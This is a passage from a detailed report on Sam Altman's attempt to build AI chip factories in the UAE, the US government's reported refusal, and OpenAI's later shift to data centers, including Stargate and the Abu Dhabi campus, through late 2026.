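Goodrich wanted OpenAI, SoftBank and other AI companies to join chip designers, foundries, private investors and the government in a very large American foundry that would make only advanced AI chips. CHIPS Act money would reduce the risk, and the customers would invest in the plant, which would assure it of orders. TSMC was already using this model in Germany and Japan, where its projects were moving faster than in Arizona.

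This is close to Altman's plan, but with a different location and different investors. It addresses TSMC's fear of empty factories better than a promise from OpenAI alone, because more customers would share the risk. But a "super-sized" American foundry would need the same scarce engineers and could also contribute to a glut. It would need a lot of public money too, and Raimondo's funds were already oversubscribed. Goodrich did not rule out business in the Gulf, as long as safeguards prevented unlawful access to the technology.

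### The replies

Altman's basic reply was that he expected a chip shortage. New fabs would open too late to relieve the shortage of early 2024, so his argument depends on his forecast for later years. The argument also supports building new fabs in general, without showing that any should be in the UAE.

According to the Times, American companies were struggling to build data centers because they didn't have enough power, while the UAE had a surplus. This favors the UAE, but mainly as a place for data centers. The fabs could be somewhere else, since chips are easy to ship.

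The need for money was a better argument for involving the Gulf in the fabs themselves. Emirati and Saudi sovereign wealth funds together reportedly managed more than $2 trillion. Andrew Feldman of Cerebras told the Post that some AI companies needed tens of billions of dollars and that no American venture fund could supply it. He had an interest in saying so, because his company was building supercomputers with Emirati money. American companies can also borrow or raise money from large technology companies, as OpenAI had done with Microsoft. Still, few private investors would pay for dozens of fabs before there were orders to fill them, though a state that wanted an AI industry for its own reasons might do so.

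G42 had responded to the charge about China by February 2024, saying it would reduce its presence there. One of its executives, Talal Alkaissi, told the Post that the company was "going all in on the U.S. relationship". American officials had been pressing the UAE for more than a year to choose between the United States and China. Before Microsoft announced its $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April, the administration obtained assurances that G42 would divest from Chinese companies, remove Chinese technology from its data centers and work to keep advanced capabilities from leaking to China.

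The Microsoft deal is the best evidence that Washington would accept a partnership with G42 under conditions. One official described the approach as "trust but verify". Gallagher called the divestment a "welcome first step", though he wanted more done about G42's remaining commercial risks. But the UAE's AI minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, had said in January that his country could not "afford to choose sides absolutely". The Senate Banking Democrats later cited reporting that G42's Chinese holdings had moved to a new investment firm, and suggested the move was meant to hide the ties. The assurances also concerned G42's data centers and investments, and nobody has reported a similar agreement for fabs.

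Altman made the strategic argument at the White House in September 2024, warning that China would work with the UAE if the United States did not. This was plausible for data centers and telecommunications, where Huawei was already well established, but much less so for leading-edge fabs, because none of the three companies that could build them was Chinese.

The warning is also hard to reconcile with G42's promises. If the UAE might go back to China whenever Washington refused it something, its break with China was conditional, and American officials had to consider what would happen to the chips and know-how after a later quarrel. Altman could answer that this was a reason to tie the UAE closer to the United States, though his critics could reply that it was a reason not to build anything there that the United States could not do without.

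## The government's answer and what became of the plan

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that the Biden administration withheld its approval of the chip venture. They wrote that a leader at the Commerce Department told Altman that nobody would be building advanced chips in the UAE. That remark is the closest thing to an answer from Raimondo's department that has become public. It fits the security objection, which was strongest against fabs in the Gulf.

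### What the department refused

The New Yorker does not date the remark or attribute it to Raimondo. The speaker could have been Raimondo, one of her deputies or the head of the bureau that issues export licenses. The remark doesn't show that the department turned down a formal application. License applications and CFIUS filings are confidential, so Altman's partners could have filed one without the public knowing. But no law required approval for the venture as a whole, and a clear warning from a senior official would have been reason enough not to apply.

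Farrow and Marantz said in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, that they had talked to more than a hundred people close to Altman, to Altman himself several times, and to national security officials from the Biden administration. By 2026 those officials could speak more freely than in 2024, though they were recalling events from about two years earlier.

The New York Times had given a milder account in September 2024, in the story that the Oman Observer also ran. It reported that some regulators had balked at parts of the plan, and that officials in Washington worried about an American company building vital technology in the Middle East. But it did not report a refusal, and it described talks with the Commerce Department, the UAE and chipmakers as continuing. The Times based its account on nine people close to OpenAI's discussions, who said Altman had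 cut his ambition to hundreds of billions of dollars.

Both accounts can be true. If the Commerce official spoke before September 2024, OpenAI could still have kept talking to the department about data centers or sites in the United States. If the official spoke later, the Times's sources could not have known what the official would say. People close to OpenAI's discussions may also have preferred to describe the talks as ongoing while the company was still looking for investors. As reported, the official ruled out only making advanced chips in the UAE, which left open Emirati investment in an American fab and Emirati data centers using chips made elsewhere.

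In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal published a third account, which the Greek newspaper To Vima ran as *How Sam Altman Outfoxed Elon Musk to Become Trump's AI Buddy*. It reported that Altman had spent years trying to build data centers and other AI infrastructure in the Middle East and to raise money there, and that the Biden administration's limits on chip exports had "thwarted" him. The limits mattered most for data centers, which need a steady supply of imported chips.

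The word "thwarted" describes Altman's own projects better than Gulf projects in general. In December 2024 the Biden administration cleared advanced chips for Microsoft's partnership with G42, according to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024). Worries that the technology would end up in China had delayed the approval. So the Commerce Department was willing to license chips for a UAE data center, slowly and with conditions, though one of its leaders had reportedly ruled out a fab there.

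### InfraCo and the turn to data centers

OpenAI had begun to move away from fabs well before September 2024. By May, Altman was raising money for InfraCo, the data center company in the Washington Post's report. The Information described what was probably the same project. According to Bisnow's summary of its report, Altman told technology executives that he planned to set up one or more companies to buy land and power and build data centers with outside capital. OpenAI would then rent the servers.

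The Post's sources expected InfraCo to serve other companies as well as OpenAI, whereas The Information described data centers for OpenAI. The Information reported that the servers would use chips that OpenAI or its affiliates had designed, and that OpenAI was talking to the chip designer Broadcom about producing the chips.

Renting suited OpenAI, which was spending more than twice what it earned and could not have paid for the buildings. InfraCo could also buy its chips from existing fabs, so it did not depend on persuading TSMC to build three dozen new ones. It also avoided the worry about engineers learning to make leading-edge chips in the Gulf. But it would still have needed a great deal of money, as well as export licenses for the chips at any site in the UAE.

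OpenAI also looked for sites elsewhere. The Times reported that in the spring of 2024, OpenAI executives pitched Japanese officials on data centers powered by nuclear plants that had shut down after the Fukushima disaster. One official laughed when OpenAI asked for 5 gigawatts, about a thousand times what an average data center uses. In Germany, the company explored building a data center in the North Sea that would draw 7 gigawatts from offshore wind turbines.

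### Courting Washington

The Times reported that political pressure pushed OpenAI toward the United States. Altman's new strategy was to win over officials by first helping to build data centers there. On September 12, 2024, he presented it at the White House to a group that included Raimondo and national security adviser Jake Sullivan.

Altman brought an OpenAI study called "Infrastructure Is Destiny", which proposed data centers that would cost $100 billion each, about 20 times as much as the most powerful ones then running. Each would hold 2 million AI chips and use 5 gigawatts of power. He told the officials that AI data centers would help re-industrialize the country and create as many as 500,000 jobs.

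The price looks low. It comes to $50,000 per chip, and Nvidia's H100 alone cost about $40,000. Unless OpenAI expected a large discount, that would leave about $10,000 per chip for the building, the power supply and everything else.

According to the Times's account of the presentation, Altman was no longer asking Raimondo to accept chip factories in the Gulf, but he still argued for working with the UAE. The administration was also moving toward working with the UAE. Later that month, President Biden and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohammed bin Zayed, told their senior officials to draw up a memorandum on cooperation in AI.

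OpenAI also hired two people from the Commerce Department who had worked on the CHIPS Act, one of them to manage future infrastructure projects and policy. They would have known how the department judged big construction projects and whom to call there. The hires came as OpenAI was turning to data centers, which the CHIPS Act does not subsidize, and they don't show that the department favored the company. According to the Journal story in To Vima, Altman considered the law's roughly $50 billion laughably small and thought it was a mistake to spread the money around.

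The New Yorker also reported that Altman sought a security clearance and then abandoned the attempt. Clearance checks cover an applicant's foreign financial ties, and his fundraising in the Gulf would have been an obvious subject. But his withdrawal does not show that the government would have refused him, and the people who decide on clearances do not decide on export licenses or foreign investments. At most, the episode shows that the Gulf money could also cause him trouble in Washington outside the Commerce Department.

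### Stargate

Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, and Altman had to start again with a new administration. OpenAI had prepared for this by sending executives to meet Trump in Las Vegas in June, where they argued for government investment in AI infrastructure. But in Altman's first contact with Howard Lutnick, then Trump's nominee to succeed Raimondo, Lutnick yelled at him for being a leftist, the Journal reported.

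On January 21, 2025, Altman and Trump announced Stargate at the White House. The new company intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centers for OpenAI in the United States. Its first equity investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, the software company Oracle and MGX, an Emirati state-backed AI fund, according to S&P Global (2025). Trump claimed Stargate would create more than 100,000 jobs, a fifth of the number Altman had mentioned at the White House four months earlier.

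S&P Global treated Stargate as a sequel to the plan of early 2024, but wrote that Altman had said he was trying to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion, which he had denied. The two plans are linked, though, as Altman had pitched SoftBank on his chip project in 2023 and discussed the later infrastructure plan with MGX. DCD's *OpenAI announces The Stargate Project* noted that OpenAI had given the White House a plan for 5-gigawatt data centers the year before, but had not yet shared specifics of what Stargate would build. Stargate had Gulf money and hundreds of billions of dollars, but it was to build data centers in the United States, not chip factories.

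### The Abu Dhabi campus and the export approvals

Four months later, Altman got his data center in the Gulf as well. On May 22, 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. It was to be the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus that Trump and the UAE's president had announced the week before, according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025). OpenAI had planned to announce the cluster during Trump's tour of the region, but the Journal reported that G42 postponed the announcement after Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now ran a competitor, complained to the White House and G42.

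In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centers, Reuters reported. The deal tied chip shipments to matching Emirati investment in the United States, according to The Decoder's *USA approves billion-dollar Nvidia AI chip exports*. American officials said the UAE planned to invest about $1.4 trillion there over ten years, a pledge that is very large even compared with the Emirati and Saudi sovereign wealth funds.

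The Journal reported that the campus was possible only because the Trump administration had decided to roll back Biden's restrictions on chip exports. In its last days in office, the Biden administration had issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, including the UAE. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. The licensing requirement from 2023 stayed in force, so the Commerce Department still had to approve the shipments.

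Microsoft received licenses in September 2025 to ship Nvidia's most advanced chips to the UAE under "stringent" safeguards, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). On November 19 the Commerce Department authorized sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi AI company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement did not specify.

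Less than two years earlier, Gallagher had asked the same department to consider putting G42 on its export blacklist. But at the ratio in OpenAI's 2024 study (2 million chips for 5 gigawatts), the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus would hold 80,000 chips, more than twice as many as the approval let G42 buy. More approvals may have followed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) cites reported agreements that would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. In July 2026 the UAE also left the country group whose members were subject to the 2023 licensing rule.

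### The campus in late 2026

G42's subsidiary Khazna is building Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman calls off Abu Dhabi visit* (2026). Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips. The arrangement resembles InfraCo because outside investors pay for the data center and OpenAI uses it.

The first phase was to cost $30 billion, about the price of one leading-edge fab. Epoch AI estimates the phase's cost at nearly $38 billion. If the rest of the campus cost the same per gigawatt, 5 gigawatts would cost $150 billion to $190 billion, well above the $100 billion Altman had quoted to Raimondo and Sullivan.

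The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. On November 18, Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction with no computing power running, and projected that two buildings would open in December. It was using year-old satellite pictures, which showed the two buildings partly finished and no clear sign of others. It did not expect the full gigawatt before early 2028.

After the United States and Israel began airstrikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site, which is near an air base that houses American troops.

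Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans as a result, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first phase would go ahead with some added protection, but the rest would probably become a network of data centers around the country, some of them underground and with air defenses. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI said it was making "good progress". Reuters could not establish how advanced the new plan was or how it would affect the cost.

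OpenAI continued to do business in Abu Dhabi despite the war. Altman called off a visit in June but was there on November 2 to sign four agreements, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. They covered AI for government offices, investment analysis for the state fund Mubadala, a five-year partnership with a G42 subsidiary, and energy. Funds from the region were also reportedly discussing a part in a new OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

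### The argument over the Gulf deals

Critics of the 2025 deals repeated the older warnings about China, and some lawmakers cited them in objecting to the chip approvals. Farrow and Marantz said on WNYC Studios that people in the AI industry and in national security had told them Altman's approach to raising money was nakedly transactional and could concentrate a new kind of power under autocracies, perhaps beyond American control. Farrow conceded that raising money in the Middle East had become standard in Silicon Valley. Marantz answered that taking a Gulf state's money for a film is different from putting the most powerful computers there.

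His distinction is a good one, because an investor who owns shares in an American data center cannot seize it. In Abu Dhabi, the state would have the building, the power supply and probably the chips within its borders. The United States could stop sending new chips after a quarrel, but it could not easily get the old ones back. The Iranian attacks gave the critics another argument, that an enemy can destroy what the United States and its companies build there. This argument had played little part in the debate over the original plan.

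Altman defended the deal in May 2025 in a reply on X to David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, calling it smart and its critics naive. His main argument was the one he had made at the White House in 2024, that China would work with the UAE if the United States did not. The Trump administration agreed, and saw the campus as a way to keep China out of the Middle East. The argument was stronger for data centers than for fabs, and the UAE had now promised to cut its AI ties with China. When he signed the agreements in November 2026, Altman also spoke of making sure that "the benefits of AI reach everyone".

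He was also defending his own investors. Semafor reported that MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March 2026. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for independent evidence that the UAE has kept its promise on China. The Commerce Department has not published the security conditions it set for G42.

### What happened to the fabs

None of the agreements Altman signed in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 was for a fab. OpenAI's role in chip making is design. In June 2026 it unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models that it developed with Broadcom, according to Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026). By December it was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of these chips in a data center it would lease from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* (2026).

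Jalapeño is closer to Tigris, the chip startup Altman pitched in 2023, than to the network of factories he was promoting when he met Raimondo. Like Tigris, it reduces OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia, but OpenAI developed it in-house and still needs another company's fab to make it.

Interest in building a fab in the UAE continued after Altman's plan ended. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that TSMC was considering an advanced plant there and had discussed it with the Trump administration. If that is right, TSMC thought the new administration might give a different answer from the one Altman got. Emirati investors could also fund chip factories in the United States, where most of the security objections are weaker. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, listed semiconductor fabrication among his country's investments in the United States when he welcomed the export approvals (*Statement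 by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, 2025).
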